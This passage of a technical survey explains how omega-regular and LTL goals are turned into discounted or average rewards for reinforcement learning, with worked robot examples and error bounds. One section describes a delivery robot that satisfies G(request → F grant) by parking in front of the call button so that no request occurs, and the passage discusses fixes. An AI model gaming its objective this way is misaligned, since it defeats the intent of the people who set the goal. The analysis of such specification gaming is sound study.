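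More memory removes the difficulty in both cases. The counting construction turns a generalized Büchi condition into an ordinary one, and the construction with a jump into one of several copies does the same for a Rabin condition. The Büchi condition is attractive because a reward can use its accepting marks directly and because good-for-MDPs Büchi automata can express every omega-regular goal. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, noting that deterministic Rabin and general nondeterministic Büchi automata both cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

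### Delays without a limit

A robot can satisfy GF charger even if the time between its visits to the charger keeps growing. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*, call this lack of a bound troubling, because designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some fixed number of steps", even when they can't say what the number is. They add a prompt "eventually" operator to LTL and define a system as satisfying a formula with this operator if a single bound k works for the whole system.

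In a random environment, a strict bound on time away can be too demanding. Each slow crossing of the hall fails with probability 1/2, and an endless run contains infinitely many trips. With probability 1, the robot will therefore eventually fail k times in a row, however large k is. Taking the ramp whenever time runs short doesn't help, because the robot would have to do so infinitely often and would eventually fall. For every k, the probability of satisfying the goal "never away for more than k steps" is therefore 0 in this building, even though the slow crossing takes only two steps on average.

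The better reply is that a positional policy on a finite product has bounded expected waits once it has settled among pairs that include an accepting one. It can't produce absences of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on by design, because it would have to remember how long the last absence was. If it has settled among m pairs, at least one of them accepting, and p is the smallest positive transition probability, then the expected wait is at most m/pᵐ steps, by the argument for accepting end components.

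That bound is finite but may be too large to be useful in practice. For m = 10 and p = 0.1, it is 100 billion steps. Recurrence also doesn't favor faster policies. A crossing that succeeds with probability 0.001 makes the average round trip 1,001 steps long instead of 3, but doesn't lower the probability of satisfying the goal.

A designer who cares about speed has to specify it in the goal. One way is to write a deadline into the formula and let the automaton count the steps. This enlarges the product and ties the goal to the length of a step. For example, the pedestrians' three 15-second steps would become nine if the model used 5-second steps. In *Finitary Winning in Omega-Regular Games*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) count simplicity and independence from such details among the main strengths of goals without time bounds. They also study a stronger, "finitary" form that rules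 out unbounded waits and keeps both advantages.

Another way is to use speed only to choose among policies equally good at satisfying the goal. Sadigh and colleagues describe earlier work by Ding and co-authors that maximises the probability of satisfying a goal of the form GF π ∧ ψ while minimising the expected cost between visits to π. The secondary criterion can also be an average reward.

### Failure that no policy can avoid

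Recurrence suits the three-room building because the slow crossing of the hall is safe. If the owner closed that crossing and built a second ramp that succeeds with probability 0.99, the robot would make 99 returns on average before falling, compared with 9 on the old ramp. Every policy would then satisfy the goal with probability 0, including one that never tries to reach the charger, so the goal would give no reason to choose the better ramp.

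This objection is serious because real machines always have some chance of breaking down. If the robot in the original building also broke down with probability 0.001 at every step, it would return about 333 times on average using the slow crossing and about 9 times using the ramp, but both would score 0. Changing the goal to "return forever or break down" does not help, since every policy then scores 1.

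One reply is to leave unavoidable breakdowns out of the model. Recurrence then ranks policies by the risks they can avoid, so it ranks the slow crossing above the ramp, however many returns the ramp would yield at first. If a mechanic always repairs the robot, the model can include the breakdowns too, because they no longer end the task.

But recurrence is the wrong goal if we care about how much the robot can achieve before it inevitably breaks down. A discounted reward fits better because, up to a constant factor, a breakdown probability of 0.001 per step changes the expected number of times the robot returns in the same way as a discount factor of 0.999.

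Recurrence can also express a limit on total risk if the agent eventually stops taking the risk. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, an agent can stay or leave, and if it leaves, it is equally likely to reach a target or a forbidden state. The agent should maximize its probability of reaching the target while keeping its probability of entering the forbidden state at 0.1 or less.

A policy that leaves with the same positive probability at each step, such as 0.001, will eventually leave, so it ends up in the forbidden state with probability 0.5. The solution is to randomize once, at the start, leaving with probability 0.2 and otherwise staying forever. The agent then reaches the target and the forbidden state with probability 0.1 each.

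Irreversible failure also interferes with training. Sadigh and colleagues note that after an agent violates a safety requirement, it can no longer reach positive reward in the product, even if the environment lets it carry on. They therefore reset the automaton after each violation, and after a set time if the agent isn't making the required visits. The reset lets learning continue, but a violation by the finished policy still counts as a permanent failure.

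### Goals that hold for the wrong reason

The formula G(request → F grant) is trivially true if no request ever occurs, and an agent can exploit this. Suppose a delivery robot can answer every request with probability 0.95, because it might get stuck on the way. If it can also park in front of the call button so that nobody can press it, doing so satisfies the formula with probability 1. An agent that maximises satisfaction probability should therefore block the button. More training would only make it block the button more reliably, because blocking is the best policy for the formula.

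Plain recurrence is harder to satisfy vacuously, because a formula such as GF charger requires the robot to visit the charger infinitely often. The robot can still satisfy this formula without doing any work, by shuttling between the hall and the charger.

Adding a recurrence requirement can stop an agent from satisfying a conditional rule by never triggering it. In the traffic task, the second light must stay unchanged for three steps, but only after the light has turned in favour of the cross street, so a light that never changes would satisfy this rule. However, the cross street's queue must also become short infinitely often, and the main road's queue must eventually stay short. As long as cars keep arriving on both roads, the light has to keep changing to meet these requirements.

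For the delivery robot, the corresponding addition is GF request, which makes blocking the button a failure. But the robot then also fails if people stop asking for deliveries, and it gains from provoking requests that nobody needs. Forbidding the interference directly is often better, with a requirement such as G ¬blocked, where "blocked" labels the states in which nobody can reach the button. This works only if the designer anticipates that the robot might block the button.

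## Discounted rewards that stand for recurrence

A constant reward for each accepting visit fails because it can rank a policy that visits accepting states often, but might stop, above one that visits them less often but is certain to continue forever. A better reward would give the same total to every run that visits accepting states infinitely often, however long the gaps between visits, and almost nothing to a run that eventually stops visiting them. Several schemes come close to this by measuring progress in accepting visits instead of steps. Each has at least one parameter that must be close enough to 1.

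### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues add one new state to the product, a target where the run ends. The designer chooses a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, the run moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise follows the original transition. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of getting there.

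A run gets through k accepting transitions without ending with probability ζᵏ, so k accepting transitions take it to the target with probability

1 − ζᵏ

This approaches 1 as k grows, so a run that would otherwise accept forever reaches the target with probability 1. The formula does not depend on the number of steps between accepting transitions, so the steady policy, which accepts on every tenth step, has a value of 1 for every ζ. The gamble, which accepts either on every step or never, has a value of 0.5.

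In the three-room building, always crossing slowly also has a value of 1. Let x be the value of always taking the ramp, starting from the hall. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and the return to the charger then either ends the run with a reward or lets the robot continue:

x = 0.9 × [(1 − ζ) + ζx], which gives x = 0.9(1 − ζ) / (1 − 0.9ζ)

The ramp policy's value is about 0.08 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.82 for ζ = 0.5. Both values are too high, since the policy fails with probability 1, but they are below 1, so the slow crossing is the better choice at either setting. With ordinary discounting, the ramp was the better choice at γ = 0.8.

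### How close to 1 is close enough

The scheme never undervalues a policy, but it can overvalue one, because a run that would eventually violate the Büchi condition may end in the target first. For example, a corridor with 40 accepting transitions in a row, followed by a dead end with none, has a satisfaction probability of 0. Its value under the scheme is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.33, for ζ = 0.99, and about 0.004 for ζ = 0.9999.

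A simple inequality limits this error:

1 − ζᵏ = (1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζᵏ⁻¹) ≤ k(1 − ζ)

The second bracket has k terms, none greater than 1. For the corridor, the bound is 0.4 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.004 at ζ = 0.9999.

For a positional policy π, let a(π) be its satisfaction probability and p(π) its probability of reaching the target. Let f(π) be the expected number of transient accepting transitions, meaning those that the agent takes before it settles in its final end component. This number is finite because the agent settles after a finite number of steps on average. Averaging the inequality over all runs gives

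a(π) ≤ p(π) ≤ a(π) + (1 − ζ) × f(π)

The error is therefore at most (1 − ζ) times the expected number of transient accepting transitions. For the ramp policy, which returns nine times on average, the bound at ζ = 0.99 is 0.09, close to the true error of 0.08.

The same inequality shows that a large enough ζ leads to the right policy. A finite product has finitely many positional policies, so f has a largest value, f_max. Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the best of the rest, and choose ζ so that (1 − ζ) × f_max < δ. If π* is a best policy and π is not, then

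p(π) ≤ a(π) + (1 − ζ) × f_max < a(π) + δ ≤ a(π*) ≤ p(π*)

So a policy that doesn't maximise the satisfaction probability can't maximise the probability of reaching the target either.

Suppose the robot can enter the corridor or take a gamble that leads to an accepting loop with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a cellar. Here δ is 0.2 and f_max is 40, so any ζ above 0.995 is high enough, though the robot already prefers the gamble above about 0.9944. At ζ = 0.99, the corridor's false value of 0.33 exceeds the gamble's 0.2, so the robot chooses the corridor, where it is certain to fail. A learner that doesn't know T can't compute f_max or δ, so it can't tell in advance which ζ is safe.

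If some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every ζ strictly between 0 and 1 works. A policy that might settle in a component without accepting transitions has a positive probability of never reaching the target, so its value is below 1.

### A test with misleading accepting transitions

That last guarantee concerns exact values. Hahn and colleagues tested it on an MDP called "deferred", in which learned values are easy to confuse. The agent makes one choice between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a component with none. The second has no accepting transitions along the way but leads to an accepting component, so it succeeds with probability 1. They trained a Q-learner for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each and averaged five experiments for each value of ζ.

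When ζ was close to 0, the learner assigned the two chains equal values, and the resulting policy succeeded with probability 0.5. As ζ increased, the success probability jumped to 1. The learned value of the misleading chain kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

The corridor shows the problem with a small ζ. At ζ = 0.5, its false value falls short of 1 by less than one part in a trillion, a difference too small for any learner to detect from samples.

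The success probability of 0.5 also reflects how the researchers' software, Mungojerrie, picks a policy. It is designed to choose at random among all actions that share the highest value. Suppose a state has an accepting loop and a non-accepting loop. Both actions have a value of 1, since an agent that takes the non-accepting loop now can still take the accepting one later. An agent that always picked the non-accepting loop would never succeed, but one that chooses randomly between them takes the accepting loop infinitely often with probability 1.

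Hahn and colleagues ran the method on 21 models with 3 to 122 environment states. A model checker with full access to the probabilities confirmed the learned maximum in each case. But the maximum was 1 in 19 of the models, where any ζ would work if the values were exact. Only two models, with maxima of 0.5 and 0.823, required the learner to find a probability below 1.

### Paying at every accepting visit

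A large ζ makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, the agent takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward. For a robot that crosses the hall slowly, that is about 30,000 steps. An 80-step episode would end in a reward less than 1 percent of the time, even if every step were accepting.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the random ending but pay a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. This doesn't change the ranking of policies. Each accepting transition leads to the target with the same probability, 1 − ζ, and a run can reach the target only once, so

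probability of reaching the target = (1 − ζ) × expected total reward

The random ending distinguishes this scheme from simply counting accepting visits. At ζ = 0.99, a policy that accepts forever collects a reward of 100 on average, whether it accepts on every step or every tenth step. The corridor yields about 33.

The random ending isn't needed either. A run survives its first i accepting transitions with probability ζⁱ, so the learner can let every run continue and multiply the next reward by ζⁱ instead. The expected total is the same. In Q-learning, the quantity towards which an estimate moves becomes

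- 1 + ζ × (the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b) after an accepting transition, and
- the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b after any other transition.

Hahn and colleagues call this a ζ-biased discount and summarise it as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". It also removes the noise that random endings add to the total reward. At ζ = 0.99, a run that would accept forever always totals exactly 100 with the biased discount, whereas with random endings its total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 99.5.

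### Eventual discounting and its error bound

In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) use the same rule with marks on states. The agent receives a reward of 1 in each accepting state, and the discount is γ after an accepting state and 1 after any other. Their γ corresponds to ζ. They call this eventual discounting because it does not penalise the agent for taking longer to return to an accepting state.

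Their main addition is a limit on how much satisfaction probability the agent can lose. A run with N accepting visits has a discounted total of (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1 for a successful run and 1 − γᴺ for a failed one, which is at most N × ln(1/γ). If V(π) is the expected discounted total and O(π) is the expected number of accepting visits in failed runs, then

P(π) ≤ (1 − γ) × V(π) ≤ P(π) + ln(1/γ) × O(π)

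where P(π) is the satisfaction probability. From this, Voloshin and colleagues derive that the policy with the highest discounted total falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

2 × ln(1/γ) × (the largest O(π) over all policies)

The factor of 2 is unnecessary, since the value can only be too high. Even with it, the loss is at most 0.008 when the largest O is 40 and γ = 0.9999. Unlike a proof that only shows a threshold exists, this bound also applies when γ is below the threshold, where the policy may not be optimal but can't be much worse than the best one.

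The bound is useful only if the largest O is finite. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough to consider deterministic positional policies, of which there are finitely many. Among randomised policies, O can grow without limit, even in the three-room building. If the robot takes the ramp with probability 0.001 each time it is in the hall and otherwise crosses slowly, it returns to the charger about 5,000 times on average before it falls. Halving that probability roughly doubles the number of returns, yet every such policy fails with probability 1.

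At γ = 0.99, this policy's value multiplied by 1 − γ is about 0.98, compared with 1 for always crossing slowly. A learner can therefore find a policy within about 2 percent of the best value that still has a satisfaction probability of 0. The theorem holds for the policy with exactly the highest value, but it gives little assurance about one that is merely close. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that some failing policies may look as good as the best ones "until the heat death of the universe".

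They reply that computers have finite precision, so a computer can represent only finitely many policies and the largest O is also finite. This is true but helps little in practice. If the computer can represent a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ for taking the ramp, the robot makes about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ returns before it falls, and no usable γ would make the bound small.

### When the value equations have several solutions

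A discount of exactly 1 between accepting visits causes another difficulty. Learning methods such as Q-learning look for values that satisfy the Bellman equations, which relate the value of each state to its immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow. In the cellar, there is no reward, no discount and no way out, so the equation is

V(cellar) = V(cellar)

which is true of any number.

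*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. From the first, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent can never leave either. Rewards are scaled so that staying in the accepting state forever is worth 1. The Bellman equation for the accepting state then has only one solution, 1, but any value solves the equation for the non-accepting state. If that value is 2, the agent prefers the non-accepting state, even though it is certain to fail there.

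A Q-learner can't correct such a value from experience. In the cellar, its usual update is α × [0 + Q − Q] = 0, so the estimate stays where it started. If every entry starts at 1, on the same scale, the ramp appears to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, the same as the slow crossing, however often the learner falls into the cellar. The same problem arises with random endings, because the chance of reaching the target from the cellar also satisfies V = V.

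Xuan and colleagues prove that the correct values are the only solution if every state in a rejecting component has the value 0. Under a given policy, a rejecting component is a set of non-accepting states that the agent never leaves once it enters. This condition is enough because the equations can be written for the accepting states alone, with each step running from one accepting visit to the next. Each such step includes one discount below 1, so these equations have a single solution. The values of the remaining states then follow from how likely each is to lead to an accepting state.

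The learner doesn't need to know where the rejecting components are to meet this condition. If every estimate starts at 0, those in a rejecting component stay at 0, since no reward ever reaches them. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, show that repeated updates from this starting point do converge for a fixed policy. A single update may not reduce the largest error, because most states have no discount. But from any non-accepting state outside the rejecting components, the agent can reach an accepting state within n′ steps, where n′ is the number of such states. If each possible transition has a probability of at least ε and the discount at accepting states is γ_B, then every n′ + 1 updates multiply the bound on the error by

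1 − (1 − γ_B) × ε^n′

For the slow crossing, n′ is 2 and ε is 0.5. With γ_B = 0.99, every three updates shrink the bound by 0.25 percent, so reducing it to 1 percent of its initial value takes about 5,500 updates. With n′ = 10 and ε = 0.1, halving the bound takes more than 7 trillion updates. These are worst-case figures, and real convergence may be much faster. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are known and the policy is fixed, so it doesn't by itself show that Q-learning converges.

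### Two discounts

The other remedy is to discount a little at every step. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed this before the work on biased and eventual discounting, partly because Q-learning can get stuck when it has no discount. Their scheme uses two discount factors, with γ_B smaller than γ and both below 1:

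| State | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Other | 0 | γ |

Since every step has a discount below 1, the value equations have a single solution, and Q-learning converges to it from any starting values under its usual conditions. In the cellar, the equation becomes V = γV, which only 0 satisfies. But a wrong starting value can take a long time to disappear. At γ = 0.99999, halving it would take about 69,000 updates even if each update completely replaced the old estimate, so starting at 0 is sensible here too.

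The cost is that the length of the gaps between accepting visits matters again. Suppose the agent goes round a loop of n steps that contains one accepting state. Starting from that state, it receives 1 − γ_B, and by the time it returns, the discounts have multiplied to γ_B × γ^(n−1). The value V therefore satisfies

V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B × γ^(n−1) × V, which gives V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B × γ^(n−1))

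The goal is certain to succeed on this loop, so the value should be 1. The table compares the scheme with a single discount of 0.99 for every state:

| Steps in the loop | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 0.99 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

When both discounts are close to 1, the value is roughly

1 / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B)

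The ratio r must therefore approach 0 as γ and γ_B approach 1. If the discounts are always equal, r stays at 1 and the value approaches 1/n, the frequency of accepting visits. One way to meet the condition is to set 1 − γ_B to the square root of 1 − γ, as with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999.

Increasing γ_B alone can therefore make matters worse. If a designer raises it from 0.99 to 0.9999 to reduce the corridor's false value, but leaves γ at 0.99999, the value of the ten-step loop falls from 0.99 to 0.53. To keep it at 0.99, the designer must also raise γ to 0.9999999.

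### Why the values approach the satisfaction probability

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for any policy on a finite product, the value approaches the satisfaction probability P as γ approaches 1 and r approaches 0. The proof bounds the value from above and below.

For the lower bound, consider an accepting state to which the agent keeps returning. The time N between visits may be random, but replacing n in the loop formula with the average of N still gives a lower bound on the value, because the average of γᴺ is at least γ raised to the average of N (Jensen's inequality). Further accepting visits within the loop can only raise the value. The value of every such state therefore approaches 1. Successful runs reach one of these states after a finite average of m steps, which multiplies their value by at least γᵐ.

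For the upper bound, let m′ be the average number of steps that a failed run takes to enter a rejecting component. It can't have more accepting visits than steps before that point, so its average return is at most 1 − γ_B^m′. Together,

γᵐ × v × P ≤ V ≤ P + (1 − P) × (1 − γ_B^m′)

where v is the smallest value among the accepting states to which the agent keeps returning. As the parameters approach their limits, v, γᵐ and γ_B^m′ all approach 1, so both sides approach P.

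Long gaps between accepting visits lower the value of successful runs through γ, while transient accepting visits raise the value of failed runs through γ_B. There are only finitely many positional policies, so a threshold exists here as well. Once each policy's value differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half the smallest gap between distinct satisfaction probabilities, the policy with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability.

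But the scheme no longer guarantees that, when certain success is possible, any parameter will work. Suppose the agent can choose between a 1,000-step loop that is certain to succeed and a gamble that reaches a ten-step loop with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails at once. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the long loop is worth 0.50 and the gamble 0.59, so the agent takes an avoidable 40 percent risk of failure. Raising γ to 0.999999 corrects this, since the long loop is then worth 0.91. Eventual discounting would rank the two correctly at any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

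### Two robots on a grid

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme on two tasks in grids of 20 cells. The robot moves in four directions. It goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall or an obstacle, it stays where it is. Both tasks used Q-learning with γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 and 100,000 episodes. The step size and the probability of a random action started at 1 and gradually fell to 0.1 and then to 0.001.

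The first robot had to reach a cell labelled a or b that it could never leave, without entering any cell labelled c:

(FG a ∨ FG b) ∧ G ¬c

The automaton has 4 states, so the product has 80 pairs. Each episode started in a random state and lasted 100 steps. On the shortest route from one corner to a safe cell, the robot has a 0.2 probability of slipping into an unsafe cell. The robot learned a longer route that succeeds with probability 1. Once it reached a safe cell, it took the automaton jump that matched the cell's label.

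Bozkurt's thesis, *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows the estimated satisfaction probability for each cell. From two cells, the robot can't avoid a 0.2 probability of failure, so the true value is 0.8. The estimates for these cells were 0.79 and 0.81, and every other estimate rounded to the correct value of 0 or 1. An episode of 100 steps can collect at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, in discounted rewards. The estimates could still reach 1 because Q-learning adds the estimated value of the next state to each reward, which accounts for rewards after the episode ends.

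The second robot worked in a nursery. It had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. Each time it left the baby, there was a 0.1 probability that it would hit the wall and wake the baby, in which case it had to notify an adult. If the baby stayed asleep, it had to go straight back to the charger without disturbing the adult. This goal needs an automaton with 47 states, so the product has 940. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and began at the charger.

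The learned policy sent the robot in different directions from the same cell, depending on whether it was heading for the baby, the charger or the adult. The experiment therefore shows that the scheme can learn a recurring task that requires memory. Bozkurt and colleagues display the policy for the four automaton states that the robot visited most, but don't report a satisfaction probability for the whole task.

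Neither task tests the parameters much. In the first, a successful robot is in an accepting state at every step after its jump, so there are no gaps between accepting visits to discount by γ. In the second, the charger and the baby are only five cells apart. Even with one accepting visit every 50 steps, the loop formula would give a value of about 0.95. A task with gaps of 1,000 steps would be a harder test.

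### Choosing a scheme

The main differences between the schemes are in when they pay and in what they guarantee:

| | Random ending, one final reward | Biased or eventual discounting | Two discounts below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | when the run ends | at the first accepting visit | at the first accepting visit |
| Effect of long gaps on exact values | none | none | lower values |
| Value of a failed run with k accepting visits | 1 − ζᵏ | 1 − ζᵏ after scaling | at most 1 − γ_Bᵏ |
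| Must be close enough to 1 | ζ | ζ, or γ in eventual discounting | γ_B, and γ much closer still |
| Any parameter works if certain success is possible | yes | yes | no |
| Value equations have one solution | only with 0 in rejecting components | only with 0 in rejecting components | yes |

For a small product with a table of values, biased discounting seems the better default. It gives reward early, has one parameter, and only requires that the table start at 0. The two-discount scheme is more attractive when a designer can't control the starting values or wants to rely on the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning, but the designer then needs some idea of how long the gaps between accepting visits might be. All the schemes require a parameter close to 1 when the best satisfaction probability is below 1, and a larger parameter usually slows learning.

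Later work has extended these schemes without removing that difficulty. Bozkurt combines the two-discount scheme with other goals in a strict order: safety first, then an LTL goal, then an ordinary reward for the quality of control. He notes that a best policy may not exist under such an ordering. Suppose a robot earns money at a workbench but must return to its charger infinitely often. It can always earn more by staying a little longer before each trip, but if it never leaves, it fails the more important goal. His thesis also covers games against an adversary, where the aim is to maximise the worst-case satisfaction probability.

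*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, identifies two remaining obstacles to practical use: designers don't know how to choose the parameters that guarantee an optimal policy, and the algorithms need too much experience. Its method uses a counter to set rewards and discounts. It also uses each observed step to work out what would have happened from other automaton states, which yields more training data without further interaction. Kazemi and colleagues instead replace discounted reward with average reward, so that an agent can learn in one unbroken run.

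## Average rewards and learning without resets

Researchers tested the discounted schemes in episodes, returning the agent to a starting state after each one. These resets fit poorly with a Büchi goal, which concerns a single infinite run, because no finite episode can show whether the run meets it. They are also impractical when nobody is there to carry a robot back to its starting point.

Discounting causes a further difficulty because a policy's discounted return depends on the starting state. Some policy is best from every state, and a table of values can represent it, but a neural network may be too small to do so. Of the policies the network can represent, one may be better from the hall and another from the charger, and an endless run has no natural starting state from which to compare them. Kazemi and colleagues cite an argument by Naik and co-authors that discounted learning is then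 not a proper optimisation problem. A discount factor close enough to 1 to reflect the long run can also make learning unstable.

Average reward needs no discount factor, and the first thousand steps of a run affect neither its average reward nor whether GF charger holds. However, with a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, the gamble had a higher average reward than the steady policy. The gamble is a bad choice only because losing it is permanent. If the agent could leave the losing branch and try again, it would eventually succeed with probability 1. Average reward is therefore a safer objective in environments where the agent can undo every mistake.

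### Why every state must be within reach

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy can take the agent from one to the other. The three-room building isn't communicating, because no route leads out of the cellar. Suppose the owner adds stairs from the cellar to the hall. The ramp policy then also returns to the charger infinitely often with probability 1. An attempt and the way back together take two steps, and nine attempts in ten succeed, so the policy's average reward is 0.45, compared with 1/3 for the slow crossing. Maximising average reward still selects the faster policy, but this no longer lowers the satisfaction probability.

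Average-reward learning algorithms need this property too. Differential Q-learning, from *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020), keeps a table of values Q and a single number r̄, its estimate of the best possible reward per step. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it computes

d = r − r̄ + (the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b) − Q(s, a)

and then adds αd to Q(s, a) and ηαd to r̄, where α is the step size and η is a positive constant. It subtracts r̄ from each reward instead of discounting the next value.

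In the building without stairs, the best average reward per step is 1/3 starting from the hall and 0 starting from the cellar, so no single r̄ is right for both. A more basic problem is that a robot learning in one unbroken run can find out that the ramp is dangerous only by trying it, and may then be stuck in the cellar.

Weakly communicating MDPs relax this requirement a little by also allowing states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, such as a lobby whose door locks behind the robot. According to Kazemi and colleagues, they are the widest class of MDPs for which any existing algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy with the best average reward from a single stream of experience.

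### How an automaton can trap the agent

The product may not be communicating even if the environment is. Kazemi and colleagues show this with the goal (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), which means that from some point on, a always holds or never holds. The automaton stays in q₀ until the agent chooses to jump, either to q₁, which accepts as long as a continues to hold, or to q₂, which accepts as long as a is absent.

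Suppose an environment has two rooms, only one of them labelled a, and the robot can stay or switch rooms at every step. Although the robot can move freely between the rooms, no sequence of moves takes the automaton from q₁ to q₂ or back to q₀. If the robot jumps to q₁ and then explores the other room, the automaton can never accept again and the robot receives no more reward. In episodic training, the next reset would return the automaton to q₀ along with the robot, so the earlier methods also depended on resets to restart the automaton.

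The same thing happens with FG a alone. It doesn't happen with GF charger and the Home and Away automaton, because that automaton's state depends only on the last label it read, and the robot can always change that label.

### Resetting only the automaton

The remedy in Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, is an extra action that returns the automaton to its starting state and leaves the robot where it is. Since the automaton is part of the agent's own software, the agent can do this anywhere, with no help from outside. The rewards are

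- 1 for each accepting transition,
- c, a negative number, for each reset of the automaton, and
- 0 for everything else.

If the environment is communicating, the product now is too. The robot can travel from any pair to the environment's starting state and reset the automaton there. This brings it to the starting pair, from which it can reach every pair in the product.

The penalty c for resetting the automaton must be large enough. Suppose the goal is FG ¬b ∧ GF g, and two circuits start at an unlabelled junction. The long circuit takes ten steps and passes one room labelled g. The short one takes five steps and passes three rooms labelled g, then one labelled b. Only a robot that eventually keeps to the long circuit satisfies the goal, and its average reward is 0.1. The robot could instead go round the short circuit forever. In each round, it would jump at the junction to the accepting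 part of the automaton, collect three rewards, and reset the automaton on reaching b. Each round takes six steps, so the average reward is (3 + c)/6. At c = −1 this is 1/3, so the robot chooses a policy that is certain to fail. The long circuit gives the higher average reward only if c is below −2.4.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always works for positional policies on the product. In outline:

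1. The best policy eventually settles in some set of pairs, and chance may decide which. Every set it might settle in gives the same average reward, because from a worse one the agent could travel to a better one.
2. This average is at least 0, since an agent that never resets the automaton never receives a negative reward.
3. Suppose the agent keeps resetting in one of these sets, and resets make up a fraction p of its steps. At most a fraction 1 − p of the steps can be accepting, so the average is at most pc + (1 − p). There are finitely many positional policies, so p has a smallest possible value, p_min. If c < −1/p_min, then pc is below −1 and the average is negative, which contradicts step 2. The best policy therefore stops resetting at some point.
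4. If the best average is positive, every set in which the agent might settle contains an accepting transition. After the last reset, the automaton starts afresh and accepts the rest of the word.
5. If the best average is 0, the product has no accepting end component, because staying in one would earn a positive average. No policy can then satisfy the goal with positive probability, so all are equally good.

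The learner isn't given p_min, so the designer has to guess c, as with ζ or γ in the discounted schemes. The proof also doesn't extend to policies with unlimited memory. For FG a in the two-room environment, an agent could stay in room a for one step, leave, reset and return, then stay for two steps, then three and so on. Its resets become so rare that its average reward approaches 1, the best possible, but it never stops leaving the room, so it fails the goal.

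The convergence guarantee as first stated also has a gap. It relied on a proof for Differential Q-learning which assumes that the equations for the best values have only one solution, apart from adding a constant to every value. The goal (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a) breaks this assumption. Staying in either room forever earns an average of 1, so the equations only require that the difference in value between q₁ and q₂ not exceed the reward lost by switching. In *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) prove without this assumption that a family of algorithms including Differential Q-learning converges to a set of solutions, each of which yields an optimal policy.

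### Goals that survive a bad start

Step 4 of the proof shows only that the automaton accepts the word from the last reset onwards. For the whole word to count as a success, adding any finite prefix to a word that satisfies the goal must produce another word that satisfies it. If at least one word satisfies such a goal, the goal is called an absolute liveness specification. In temporal logic, these specifications are the satisfiable formulas φ that are equivalent to F φ.

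The goal G ¬b ∧ GF g lacks the property. A robot could enter b, reset the automaton and then keep visiting g forever. It would receive the same average reward per step as a robot that had never entered b, even though it had permanently violated the goal.

Fairness specifications, which also remain true when a finite beginning is removed, are a smaller class:

| Goal | True after adding a beginning | True after removing one | Class |
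|---|---|---|---|
| GF a | yes | yes | fairness |
| FG a | yes | yes | fairness |
| F a | yes | no | absolute liveness only |
| G a | no | yes | neither |
| G(request → F grant) | no | yes | neither |

The last goal fails because adding one request to a word with no grants makes it false.

Fairness matters when the environment is only weakly communicating. Suppose a robot can leave a lobby by two doors, one of which leads through an anteroom labelled a, and can never go back. If the goal is F a, a robot that takes the other door has failed for good, and resetting the automaton cannot help. Under a fairness specification, nothing that happens in the lobby affects whether the robot can still succeed, so Kazemi and colleagues extend their method to weakly communicating environments only for fairness specifications.

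The method therefore excludes every goal that a single mistake can violate, including Sadigh and colleagues' grid task, with its forbidden region C, and the requirement (FG goal) ∧ (G ¬trap). A designer can replace such a goal φ with F φ, but this changes its meaning. For example, F G ¬b allows the robot to enter b any finite number of times. Part of this limitation comes from learning without resets, regardless of the rewards, because a robot that has to discover the dangerous rooms by entering them violates G ¬b as soon as it finds one.

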